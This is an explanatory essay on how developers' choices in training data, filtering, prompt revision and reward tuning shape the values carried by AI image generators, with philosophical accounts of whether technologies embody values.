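# Embedded values in AI image-generation tools: how developers choose the values a system carries into society

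## How does an image generator turn a request into a picture?

An image generator is a software product that turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and the image tool inside ChatGPT are well-known examples. Each is built around an image model, the trained neural network that produces the pixels, and companies usually add filters and rewriting steps around it. OpenAI said in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its generator was producing 4 billion pictures a week.

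A prompt is often only a few words long, so the generator supplies most of what a viewer sees. Some of that added detail relates to values, which are things people consider worth promoting or respecting, such as equality, accuracy, modesty or free expression. Developers influence this detail at many points, sometimes without having thought about it.

### What the words leave open

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes two pictures that fit the request "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom" equally well. In one, the teacher leads the class and the students raise their hands to speak, which suggests a school where authority belongs to the teacher. In the other, the teacher leans towards a student to listen, which puts more weight on the student's voice.

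Much else is missing from the request too. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, sorted the kinds of detail that descriptions of scenes omit. Applied to the classroom, their categories come out roughly like this:

- Things so ordinary that nobody mentions them. The people wear clothes, light comes from somewhere, and the walls have a colour.
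- The type of person or object. "Teacher" fixes an occupation but no age, sex or skin colour, and "students" could be six years old or thirty.
- The place and its culture. The script on the board, the uniforms (if any) and the number of children per desk differ between countries. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a man counting money in a car, where the look of the banknotes and the side of the steering wheel depend on a country that the sentence never names.
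- Implied objects. Cutting a cake implies something to cut it with, and a classroom implies furniture.
- Style and viewpoint. The picture could be a photograph or a woodcut, seen from the back row or from the teacher's desk.

Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish these omissions from ambiguity. In "the man picked up the bat", the bat could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but the writer presumably meant one of them, so a picture of the other is a misunderstanding. The user may not have had a sex in mind for the teacher, in which case there is no intention for the generator to match.

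An *open request* is a prompt that leaves a value-relevant detail unstated. A prompt can be open about one detail but not another. One prompt that Lyu and colleagues looked at when building their test collection describes a manager who rewards either an individual or a team for excellent work. It leaves open whether the picture honours the individual or the group, but the phrase about excellent work already establishes that achievement is what counts. The researchers screened 2,953 such scenarios and discarded 180 for problems of this sort. Nearly any prompt is open in some respect, and a user can add words to specify a particular detail but can never specify them all.

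### How the image model works

Most image models are diffusion models, which developers train by damaging pictures with random noise and having a network learn to undo the damage. The training material is a very large collection of pictures with captions. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, a description of an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, give the current form of the method. A computer stores a picture as a long list of numbers, x₀. The training software draws an equally long list of random numbers, ε, and mixes the two:

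xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

The number t sets the amount of damage. At t = 0 the picture is clean, and at t = 1 only noise remains. The network receives the damaged picture xₜ, the value of t and the caption, and must estimate the difference ε − x₀, the direction from the clean picture x₀ to the noise ε. The software measures the squared error of the estimate, adjusts the network slightly to reduce that error, and moves on to another picture.

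A network that can estimate this direction can also recover the picture. Suppose one entry of the clean picture is 0.8 and the noise for that entry is −0.2. Halfway along, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.3. The direction is −0.2 − 0.8 = −1.0. Stepping back from 0.3 by half of this direction gives 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.8, the original value.

To make a new picture, the generator starts at t = 1 with pure random noise that has no picture underneath. The user's prompt takes the place of the caption. *How to Read a Generative AI Image System* (Salvaggio, 2023) describes a prompt as a caption for an image that does not exist yet. The network estimates a direction, the generator takes a small step against it, and this repeats until t reaches 0. *WeLM-Image* (2026), the report on Tencent's image model for its WeChat app, describes a standard version that takes 50 steps and a fast version that takes eight.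 The early steps, when noise is high, mostly fix the layout and content of the scene, such as the teacher's position in the classroom. The late steps refine texture, such as the weave of the teacher's jacket.

The network takes in the prompt through layers that relate each part of the image to the words. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains this mechanism, called cross-attention. The whole process usually runs on a compressed version of the image, because working on every pixel would take too much computation. The model in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), which Xu and colleagues used as their base, shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16, so a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 points. A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

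Two properties of this method matter for values. First, the starting noise differs each time, so the same prompt yields a different picture on each run. One picture of a male teacher is therefore almost no evidence of how a generator depicts teachers, and any claim about that needs many pictures. Second, the method is designed to reproduce the mix of pictures in the training data. If 70 of every 100 training pictures with a certain caption showed a woman, an ideally trained model given that caption would also produce a woman about 70 times in 100. Real models depart from this ideal, and later stages of training push them further from it, but they start from the frequencies in the training data.

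Some recent systems build the image inside a language model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts the company's earlier DALL·E, a diffusion model, with an autoregressive image generator that is part of the chat model. An autoregressive generator produces an image as a sequence of pieces, each depending on the pieces before it, much as a language model produces a sentence. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) describes hybrid designs that write text piece by piece but make images by removing noise, sometimes within one network. *WeLM-Image* is close to this type. It puts words and image data in one sequence, with separate parameters for understanding and for drawing. In such systems, associations that the network learned from text can also affect what a classroom looks like. However, many pictures would still fit the request, and the network has to produce one.

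### The route through a commercial product

When a person types the classroom request into a commercial product, it goes through other steps before reaching the image model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the checks in one such product. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) describes the rewriting step that OpenAI and Google place before the image model. The sequence below combines the two accounts.

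1. *Policy check.* A language model compares the request with the company's rules and refuses it if it breaks them. The classroom request passes.
2. *Prompt revision.* A language model rewrites the request, for instance by expanding or translating it. "A teacher and students communicating in a classroom" might become a paragraph that mentions wooden desks, morning light and a woman in her thirties at a whiteboard (an invented example, but typical of the kind of addition).
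3. *Generation.* A monitoring model screens the text and any uploaded pictures on their way in, and the image model then draws.
4. *Output check.* The monitoring model inspects the finished picture and blocks it if it violates the rules. Otherwise the user sees it.

In the second step, a language model can settle details that would otherwise be left to the image model. If the revised prompt describes the teacher as a woman in her thirties, the language model has chosen the teacher's sex before the image model starts work. Users typically cannot switch the revision off. Urman and colleagues note that programmers can see the revised text through the companies' programming interfaces, but people using the ordinary web pages cannot. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a further layer of this kind, a "thinking mode" in which the system can search the web and reason about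 a basic prompt before it generates the image.

Not every generator has all these steps. Anyone can download and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and a person who runs one at home decides which other steps to add. Urman and colleagues used two open-weight models, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev, that have no built-in revision step.

### The decisions made in training

Before any request arrives, the developer has made a longer series of decisions about what the image model learns from.

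The first step is *collecting* pictures. Salvaggio recounts that Stable Diffusion drew on LAION-5B, a list of web addresses for about five billion pictures, each with the text that accompanied it online. Developers now often mix web material with other sources. *Lens* (2026), the report on another recent model, lists public photographs, public synthetic images, private data and artificially rendered text.

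The developer then *filters* the pictures. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes a pipeline whose first stage has eight filters. Several do routine cleanup, such as removing broken or duplicate files. Another removes pictures that the developer considers inappropriate, and a later stage keeps those that look appealing. Filters for visual appeal commonly use an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores how good each picture looks. The filtered set can still be very large. *WeLM-Image* reports a curated pool of about 600 million images.

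*Captioning* determines which words the model connects with which sights. Early collections used whatever text appeared beside a picture on the web. Many developers now have another model write the captions. *Lens* used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model that can also read images, to write a long, detailed English caption for each of roughly 800 million pictures. If the captions regularly mention a teacher's clothes but never the mood of the class, the image model gets many examples that connect words with clothes and none that connect words with moods.

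Last comes *tuning to human ratings*. In the procedure of Xu and colleagues, people score pictures from 1 to 5, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores. The image model then produces a group of pictures for the same prompt. The reward model scores them, and the training software compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

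Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and pictures with a negative advantage less likely. The model's output then no longer simply reflects the mix of pictures in its training collection, because whatever the raters liked becomes more common. Xu and colleagues use one reward for faithfulness to the prompt, another for aesthetic quality, and a third for portraits. The scoring guide for portraits includes facial attractiveness as a criterion.

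### Default, bias and harm

A *default* is what a generator tends to show when a request leaves details unspecified. It can be the same result nearly every time, or a mix of results in stable proportions. All the stages above affect it, so the product's default may differ from that of the image model inside it.

*Bias* is a systematic tilt in what the pictures show. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #4* (2023), from a company that hosts AI models, describes two forms. In one, some visual features appear too often or too rarely, as when every office worker wears a tie. In the other, the pictures repeat a cultural stereotype, as when every bride wears a white dress and veil. Judging whether a feature appears too often requires a standard of comparison. Suppose a generator shows a woman in 70 of 100 pictures of a teacher. It over-represents women compared with an even split, but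 under-represents them compared with a country where 80 of 100 teachers are women. The word "bias" doesn't specify the standard, so people sometimes disagree about whether a generator is biased even when they agree about what its pictures show.

*Representational harm* is harm caused by how a group is depicted. Urman and colleagues list three forms from earlier research: erasure, exoticism and stereotyping. A generator can be biased and do almost no harm, for example by putting a tie on every office worker. Never showing a bride in a red sari is more serious, because it leaves out a great many real brides.

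Some defaults exist because a developer wanted them. Xu and colleagues decided that attractive faces were worth promoting and used a portrait reward to train their model accordingly. In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI states that it aims for the model to fill in unstated details with a relevant range of possibilities, "rather than defaulting exclusively to the most common demographics".

Other defaults come from patterns in the training data that nobody chose. Salvaggio's example is the word "wedding". People who caption photographs online tend to write "wedding" when a man marries a woman, and "gay wedding" when two men marry. Linguists call the first category unmarked, because speakers treat it as normal and feel no need to specify it. A model trained on such captions associates the bare word "wedding" with a man and a woman. This can happen even if no developer has a view about marriage and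 the people who wrote the captions were only labelling their photographs.

Many cases lie between these two. The *Lens* team deliberately chose English for its captions, but may not have chosen anything about how a classroom in Thailand should look. Hugging Face suggests that training data mainly in English will probably convey rather Western values, which would then be a by-product of a decision about language. What a developer knows also matters. OpenAI measured what its generator showed for open requests such as "a doctor" and published the figures in the 2025 addendum. A developer who releases a product after seeing such figures did not choose the pattern in the way that Xu and colleagues chose attractive faces, but does know about it.

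## What does it mean for a technology to embody a value?

Xu and colleagues chose their portrait reward, whereas the wedding default came about without anyone choosing it. In everyday speech, both might count as values "in" a generator. Some philosophers reject this usage because they hold that only people have values. Others would accept it for the portrait reward but not for the wedding default, and on a few accounts, both count. Philosophers developed these positions by arguing about guns, bridges and sea dikes, mostly before image generators existed.

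### The claim that technology is neutral

On the neutral view, a tool is neither good nor bad, and only its uses can be. A person can murder someone with a knife or peel an orange for someone who is starving, and it is the same knife. (This is a claim about what tools are. Whether a developer should try to stay neutral between users' values is a separate matter.) Heyndels notes that explicit defences of the view are hard to find among philosophers, and that Joseph Pitt is the clear exception. In a 2014 chapter titled "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", Pitt argued that technological artefacts, the objects people make to do a job, contain no values. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

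1. If an artefact contains values in any interesting sense, people must be able to find them by examining it.
2. People cannot find values that way.
3. So artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt defends the second step with the example of a road bridge supposedly built low to keep certain people out. The blueprint gives the bridge's height, the depth of its roadbed and many other measurements, and Pitt sees no principled way to pick out one of them as a human value. He also asks whose value it would be, since a university football stadium, for example, may mean prestige to the president and a route into professional sport to the players.

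The trivial sense in the third step comes from how engineers make decisions. An engineer who chooses between a proven way of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper, less tested one has to weigh safety against cost, and the ceiling reflects that choice. But every human decision involves values in this way, so Pitt concludes that we learn nothing about technology in particular from this.

The blueprint argument seems to fit an image model well, because the trained network is a very long list of numbers, none of them labelled "beauty" or "male". Miller replies that a value can be present without being easy to find. The bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from lying down on it, whether or not passers-by realise why the bars are there. Miller adds that people often can find the value by asking what a feature is for, and proposes a test: an artefact embodies a value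 if it has a function that serves the value, needs certain features to perform that function well, and has those features for no other reasonable purpose. The bench does not clearly pass, because bars also help some people to stand up. The portrait reward passes more easily, because it is hard to think of a reason for scoring facial attractiveness other than wanting attractive faces.

Miller answers the triviality objection by arguing that values in material things last. A decision built into a structure still affects people after its makers have died or changed their minds. The New York subway, with its many staircases and few lifts, is now practically impossible to make fully accessible to disabled people, though the original builders could have done it. This reply is weaker for an image model that its developer updates every few months, because a model is much easier to replace than a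 tunnel. It is stronger for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

### Winner and the low bridges

The bridge in Pitt's example comes from Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner wanted to show that a design can settle a political question before anyone uses it. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s to the 1970s, put some two hundred low overpasses across the parkways of Long Island. Some cleared the kerb by only nine feet, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. White families with cars could drive to Moses's new park at Jones Beach, but poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, could not take a bus there along the parkways. According to Winner, Moses had the overpasses built low to keep them out.

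How much of this is true is still disputed. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced Caro's evidence to conversations with two men, Sidney Shapiro and Lee Koppelman. Only Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, could report what Moses had ordered, and he recalled an instruction to build low. Koppelman, a regional planner, had noticed the low bridges much later and measured one with a yardstick.

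Joerges also found ordinary explanations for the height. American parkways generally excluded buses and lorries, so the bridges blocked vehicles that were already banned, and building higher bridges would have been expensive. Ordinary roads and a railway also served Long Island. An article from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, quotes the historian Kenneth Jackson as saying that "Caro is wrong" and that cost determined the height. It also reports that a bus company's 1937 timetable listed daily services from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach.

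Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, measured the clearance of parkway bridges. The Daily Parker's *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (2017) quotes his results: the original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway have an average eastbound clearance of 2.73 metres, compared with 3.08 and 3.13 metres on two other parkways of the same period. Campanella does not think the ban on buses was itself racial. He attributes it to the idea of a parkway as a kind of park, where noisy commercial traffic would be out of place, as NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports.

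The measurements make it hard to say that Moses simply followed normal practice, but they don't establish his motive, since a builder who wanted to save money would also build low. It seems fair to conclude that the bridges were unusually low, that one well-placed witness said this was meant to keep buses out, and that the bridges probably kept fewer people from the beach than the story suggests. The example is still in use, and Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) discuss it before turning to social media algorithms.

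Some of Winner's other examples bear more directly on image generators. In the 1880s the Chicago manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. He wanted to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union, and the factory abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was broken. McCormick's intention was clear, but he was the buyer, and Winner does not suggest that anyone had designed the machines to break unions.

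In two further cases nobody intended the harm. Buses, pavements and buildings shut many disabled people out of public life, mostly because designers had not thought about them. University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000 and made sense only for large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner argues that agricultural research had favoured large farms for decades, so new machines regularly suited them. A male default that comes from lopsided training data is much more like the harvester than the bridges.

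### Designed for a value, and good at serving it

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, Dutch philosophers of technology, offered a stricter account in 2014, based on a link between values and reasons. If something is valuable in some respect, people have reasons to respond to it favourably, for instance by admiring or using it. For the value to belong to the object, those reasons must come from the object itself. Someone who has promised a vase to a friend has a reason to keep it safe, but that reason comes from the promise and would apply equally to an ugly vase.

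Their definition has two conditions and a link between them. An artefact embodies a value if:

1. *Design.* The designers made the artefact for that value.
2. *Effect.* Using the artefact helps to bring about the value, or would do so in suitable circumstances.
3. *Link.* The artefact has this effect because the designers made it for that value.

"Using" here means proper use, the kind the designers planned for and explained to users. A sea dike meets all three conditions. Engineers design it to protect people from floods, and it protects them because of that design. A bread knife can help someone to kill, but its designers made it to cut bread, so it fails the first condition and does not embody killing. A badly designed pacemaker fails the second because its makers meant it to improve patients' lives and it doesn't. The third condition excludes luck by requiring that the design produce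 the intended result. If a dike crumbled and the rubble happened to hold back the sea, the town would be safe, as the builders intended, but not because of their design.

Van de Poel uses the same definition to separate three kinds of value that people often confuse. *Intended* values are the ones the designers aim at. *Embodied* values are those that the designers intended and that proper use would bring about. *Realised* values are those that actual use brings about. With the bad pacemaker, well-being is intended but not embodied. A self-driving car that crashes and kills several people has realised the opposite of safety on that occasion, but a single crash does not show that the design is unsafe, because misuse or freak conditions may have caused it. If Shapiro remembered correctly, Moses certainly intended exclusion, but the bus timetable makes it doubtful how far his bridges realised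 it.

The distinction affects how people judge a product and how they fix it. If they judged it by intentions alone, a developer could excuse almost anything by having meant well. Judging by results alone would make the developer responsible for every misuse, and nobody could assess a product before its release. The three terms also help identify what to change. If the design is sound but people use it badly, the use has to change. If the design does not deliver what its makers intended, they have to change the design. If it causes a harm nobody had considered, the designers may need to add a new value to their aims, such as fair treatment after a system turns out to discriminate.

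### Systems made of more than one thing

A commercial image generator works only through a combination of equipment, people and rules, just as keeping a coast dry takes engineers, inspectors and regulations as well as dikes. Van de Poel calls such systems sociotechnical, and in 2020 he extended the account to cover AI systems of this sort. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) illustrates the idea with an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. The fairness of the system depends partly on the algorithm and partly on whether officials may depart from its advice and whether citizens can appeal.

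Van de Poel's account has five kinds of component. The image-generator examples below are an application of it.

- *Technical artefacts* are designed objects such as the dike. The image model and the page where users type their prompts belong here.
- *People* use, operate and design the system. They have values and can build them into things, but Van de Poel thinks it would be a category mistake to say that people embody values, because nobody designed them.
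- *Institutions* are social rules. Drivers in the Netherlands must keep to the right or the police will fine them, and this rule embodies traffic safety. A company's usage policy, with the threat of a closed account behind it, works in a similar way.
- *Artificial agents* are programs that operate autonomously, interact with their surroundings and adapt to them. The language model that revises prompts comes closest, though it may not change between one request and the next. On Van de Poel's view such programs have no intentions, so they can embody values but cannot build values into anything else.
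- *Technical norms* are rules that govern artificial agents through code. An example is a standing instruction that tells the language model to vary the people it describes.

Developers rarely design a whole system of this kind from scratch, so Van de Poel relaxes the first condition. A system embodies a value if it helps bring about that value because of components designed for that purpose. Its other components need not embody the value. A generator could embody the protection of children through one filter at the end of the process, even if nobody thought about children while training the image model.

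Unlike a dike, an AI system that adapts can drift away from the values its designers gave it. Van de Poel calls this "disembodying" a value. An image model with fixed parameters does not drift this way, but a developer can get the same result by accident, for example by pairing a new model with an old filter that doesn't recognise its style of picture. For this reason, Van de Poel wants developers to keep monitoring a system after release and redesign it where necessary.

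### Three cases

Suppose a developer adds a filter to block sexual pictures of children, and it catches nearly all of them in ordinary use. The filter clearly embodies the value of child protection, because the developer designed it to protect children and that design does protect them. If a few users find a way round it, the realised value falls short but the embodied value stays the same, just as a dike is still a safety structure after a freak storm overtops it. If the filter misses half of what it should catch, it is less clear that it embodies child protection. The filter may also block harmless family photographs of a baby in the bath. The developer did not aim at that, so on this account the loss to parents is a side effect and not an embodied value. With an open-weight model, a user may be able to remove the filter. That amounts to redesign, and the new system no longer embodies the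 protection.

Suppose an image generator shows a man in 85 of 100 pictures for the open request "a doctor", and nobody at the company wanted this. The designers wanted a model that reproduces the patterns in its training pictures, and they built one, so faithfulness to the data is an embodied value. The skew toward men fails the first condition because nobody designed for it. Van de Poel discusses a similar case, a recommender system that traps its users in echo chambers although its designers only wanted to serve them. He would say that such a system fails to embody a good value, not that it embodies a bad one. But he adds that when a harm keeps recurring, the designers at some point come to have a duty to design against it.

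Suppose a developer instructs the language model to describe people of varied ethnic backgrounds, so that the pictures include more of the world's population. For "a doctor", the rule does what the developer wanted. For "a thirteenth-century English king", it produces pictures of kings with the wrong ethnicity, which is roughly what happened with Google's Gemini in 2024. Whether the generator embodies inclusion depends on the range of requests. If most requests leave ethnicity open and the rule works for those, the generator embodies inclusion, though the historical pictures show that it does not reliably embody accuracy. If the rule went wrong on most requests, inclusion would be only an intended value. The definition includes the phrase "suitable circumstances" but does not specify how many kinds of request a design has to handle, so someone has to decide that before applying it.

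Of the three cases, the male default is the hardest for Van de Poel's account. Van de Poel requires intention because, if every effect counted, a bread knife would embody killing, and every object would embody an endless list of values that somebody could use it to serve. But killing is not a proper use of a bread knife, whereas the male doctor appears when a user types a short prompt, just as the developer expects. A rule that counted only the regular effects of proper use would exclude killing with a bread knife and include the male default, without referring to intention.

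Not every regular effect of a technology expresses a value. Image generators use electricity whenever they run, but it would be odd to say that they embody a dislike of saving energy. Their tendency to show doctors as men is a stronger candidate for an embodied value, because it looks as if someone had judged men to be the normal doctors, whether or not anyone did.

Colour film is a close precedent. Miller describes how early colour film contained many pigments suited to light skin, while darker skin came out monotonous. The standard card for calibrating colours in photo development showed a white woman. The makers may not have intended to serve dark-skinned customers badly, but Miller suggests that such results can reveal a tacit judgement about who the customers are and what they need, and he is willing to call that judgement embedded in the film.

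On a strict reading, the requirement of intention excludes a generator's tendency to depict men by default, even if the company knows about it, because the company did not design for it. It seems wrong that a company could prevent a value from counting as embedded simply by deciding not to act on what it knows. The requirement is useful for judging whether developers achieved what they set out to do, but it is too narrow for identifying which values a generator carries into society.

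### Accounts that do without intention

*How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* (Klenk, 2020) argues that an artefact's value depends on its affordances, the actions it makes more likely in given circumstances, whatever its designer intended. For example, a knife's handle makes someone in a kitchen more likely to pick up the knife and chop with it.

Klenk objects that accounts based on intention make values hard to know and do not allow an artefact's values to change. The dispute over Moses illustrates the first objection. Historians can measure a bridge, but they rely on one engineer's memory for the intention behind it. Outsiders face a similar problem when a company keeps its design discussions private, but they can test what its image generator makes easy by running the same prompt several hundred times and counting how often each kind of image appears.

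On this approach, the male default clearly embodies a value. A user who types "a doctor" usually gets a man, and a user who wants a woman has to add a word. Other philosophers have suggested grading affordances by their force. A default is a weak push, since anyone who notices it can override it with one extra word, while a refusal makes a picture impossible to get from that product. Even a weak push can have large effects when a generator produces billions of pictures a week and most users accept what they are given.

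This approach still risks attributing too many values to a technology unless it specifies which affordances matter, since a bread knife does make stabbing easier. An affordance is also a relation between an object and a person. A fluent writer who has noticed an image generator's default can easily add a word to the prompt, but this is harder for a child or someone working in a second language. The same generator therefore influences some people more than others, which makes it doubtful whether the value is in the generator at all.

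Peter-Paul Verbeek's theory of mediation has a related problem. Verbeek holds that technologies shape how people see themselves and their situation, so that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman. Miller carried a rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role and reports that it felt like "a heavy broomstick". He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager was like becoming a superhero. If the value a technology embodies depends on how people experience it, that value varies from person to person. Counting the pictures a generator produces avoids this problem, at least for the question of what the generator shows.

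### Do technology and society produce values together?

Some critics go further and reject the idea that values can be put into machines. They point out that a value is something people regard as important, and that its meaning keeps changing. Respect for persons, for instance, came to require that doctors get patients' consent before experimenting on them. A program, these critics argue, is a set of instructions and contains no such thing. People attribute values to a system because of what it does among other people and institutions. Technology and people's values change each other, an idea usually called *co-production*.

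One of their examples is a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker of an advertisement on a social network for jobs in science and engineering. The wording was gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. Many advertisers compete to reach younger women, so showing them an advertisement costs more, and the automatic auction tended to show the job advertisement to men instead. The critics conclude that the bias came from the combination of the code, the advertisers' bidding and the consumer habits that advertisers expected of women, rather than from the code itself.

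Another example is the Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Its designers built it to protect Israeli lives, while its opponents may see it as an instrument of domination. Suppose that Hamas finds a tactic that gets more rockets through. The system now protects people less well, although nobody has changed it, and the critics ask whether it has lost a value it once embodied.

Defenders of embedding can reasonably answer much of this by claiming that a design affects what a system produces, without claiming that a value is literally a part of the machine. One can test this by changing the design while keeping the users, the prompts and the surrounding society the same, and seeing whether the pictures change. If a new instruction to the language model then raises the number of women from 15 to 50 in every 100 pictures of doctors, the instruction is responsible for the increase. The same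 test works for the advertisement, which could have reached more women if the auction had given less weight to price, even though the code would still not mention sex.

The missile example is harder. The distinction between embodied and realised values can explain a single successful attack, but not a permanent change in the surroundings. If the sea level rises permanently, a dike will eventually stop protecting the town in ordinary weather. Anyone who holds that the dike embodies safety must then admit that it no longer does, even though the dike itself has not changed. Embodiment therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the object. Miller accepts a version of this when he says that a gun floating in outer space, with no people and no use, has no value either way.

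Disagreement about a system does not by itself refute the embedding view. Miller compares values in artefacts with money. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people share certain beliefs, but it remains one even if somebody doubts it. The comparison works where there is wide agreement, as there is about protecting children from sexual exploitation. It works less well for equality, since developers who aim for different proportions of men and women could all call the result fair. A developer can design a generator to produce a certain proportion and check whether it does, but whether that proportion amounts to equality is a question of interpretation, which people outside the company have as much right to answer as the developer does.

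The embedding view also has to allow for values changing over time. Kudina and van de Poel, one of whom devised the account for AI systems, hold that values guide how people deal with a technology and also emerge from those dealings. A culture's beliefs get into the training data, and the finished system can then reinforce or challenge them. A developer who lists values before training therefore cannot treat the list as final. Critics have made the same point about value sensitive design, a method for bringing values into design work, when its users treat values as universal.

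Finally, the developer does not control what users do with the pictures. A magazine editor might ask for "a doctor" four times, get two women and two men, and print only the men. Readers would then see only male doctors, even though the generator produced an even split.

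## How does training data build in values?

Developers decide which pictures their model learns from, but few of these decisions look like moral ones. When an engineer picks a source, a language or a cut-off score, some kinds of people and scenes become more common in the training data and others become rarer. This process is easiest to see in Stable Diffusion, because the organisation that supplied its pictures also published the list of them.

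### Where the pictures come from

LAION is a non-profit that Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, founded in 2021. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) describes how it assembled LAION-5B, a collection of captioned pictures. LAION worked from the archive of Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has copied public websites since 2008. The captions are alternative text, short descriptions that website owners can attach to pictures for people who cannot see them. LAION took more or less whatever it found, and researchers later discovered more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in the collection and hate speech in the captions.

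The method favours pictures posted on public websites with a description, and it misses those that were never put online, such as prints in an unscanned family album. Online shops and stock-photo agencies both post and describe their pictures. In the large subset that Taylor and colleagues studied, 25 web domains supplied about 36% of the pictures, and most of those domains belonged to shops, stock-photo sites and web hosts.

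LAION also narrowed the collection by language, keeping only the 2.37 billion pictures with English captions, about 40% of the full 5.86 billion, for the subsets used to train Stable Diffusion. A photograph of a Lagos wedding with a Yoruba caption would have been excluded, however good it was. LAION later used a model to translate other captions into English, and its *News & releases* lists a set of 3 billion. Translation would bring the photograph back, but its caption would use whatever English word the model chose for the ceremony.

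### What developers remove

Removing a category of pictures can change the balance among those that remain. This happened to OpenAI in 2022 with its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how, to prevent the model from producing sexual or violent pictures, the company trained classifiers to find such pictures among several hundred million. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all of them, even though this meant many false alarms. They removed roughly 5% of the data, most of which broke no rule.

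OpenAI then compared two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one trained on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first version produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. The likely cause was that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% but that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

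These percentages seem too small to explain the whole change. If 100 captions mentioned women and 100 mentioned men, the filter would leave 86 and 94, so women would still make up about 48% of the total. Either the filter removed a much larger share of some kinds of picture than others, or training exaggerated the difference.

The remedy was to give some of the surviving pictures more weight. OpenAI explains it with cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset holds 100 photographs of each, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. That leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs, and counting every dog twice during training restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a given picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered set. The weight of a picture was then

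weight = P(unfiltered) / P(filtered)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The weighting gave more influence to the kinds of picture that the filter had made scarcer. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values.

The correction undid only the damage from the filter. A model that matched the unfiltered data would still show more men than women as chief executives, and OpenAI put that problem outside the scope of the work. In van de Poel's terms, the filter embodied protection from sexual and violent imagery, and the loss of images of women was a side effect. When OpenAI measured that loss and decided how much of it to repair, it also chose the mix of people in its unfiltered data as its standard.

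OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened the previous version's broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, partly because the broad filters had removed so many pictures of women.

### How a beauty score selects pictures

LAION's images with English captions still included many dull or ugly ones, so Schuhmann built an aesthetic predictor to select the attractive ones. The predictor estimates how people would answer if asked how much they liked a picture on a scale from 1 to 10 (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*).

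The predictor does not work on the pixels directly. CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures with words, first turns each picture into a list of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on, that summarises its content and style. The predictor multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the scores come close to people's ratings. Schuhmann also tried more complicated versions, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better. He chose the simple one because its ranking of the LAION pictures looked best "in our subjective view". In a video that Taylor and colleagues found, he said he also decided by taste how much each source of ratings should count.

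There were three such sources:

- *Aesthetic Visual Analysis* supplied about 60% of the pictures. Computer scientists had copied these photographs and their scores from dpchallenge.com, an English-language photography contest, covering 2002 to 2012. A typical photograph had about 200 votes.
- *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* supplied about 34%. These were AI-generated pictures, which 294 enthusiasts made and rated. The 50 most active gave 87% of the ratings. The documentation itself warns that these people were largely Western, educated and rich, and that their taste would lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy".
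- *LAION-Logos* supplied the remaining 6%, mostly logos and lettering, with ratings from 18 volunteers.

In the second and third sources, most pictures had a rating from only one person. In the contests, members judged each photograph against a theme, such as skyscapes, so a 6 in one contest did not mean the same as a 6 in another. Photographs in contests on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, so the predictor may have learned to give pictures lower scores for showing fear.

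Averaging loses information too. Suppose every voter gives one photograph a 5, while half the voters give a second photograph a 1 and the rest give it a 9. Both photographs average 5, so the predictor learns to give them the same score. The researchers who collected the contest photographs found that the ones voters disagreed about tended to be unconventional.

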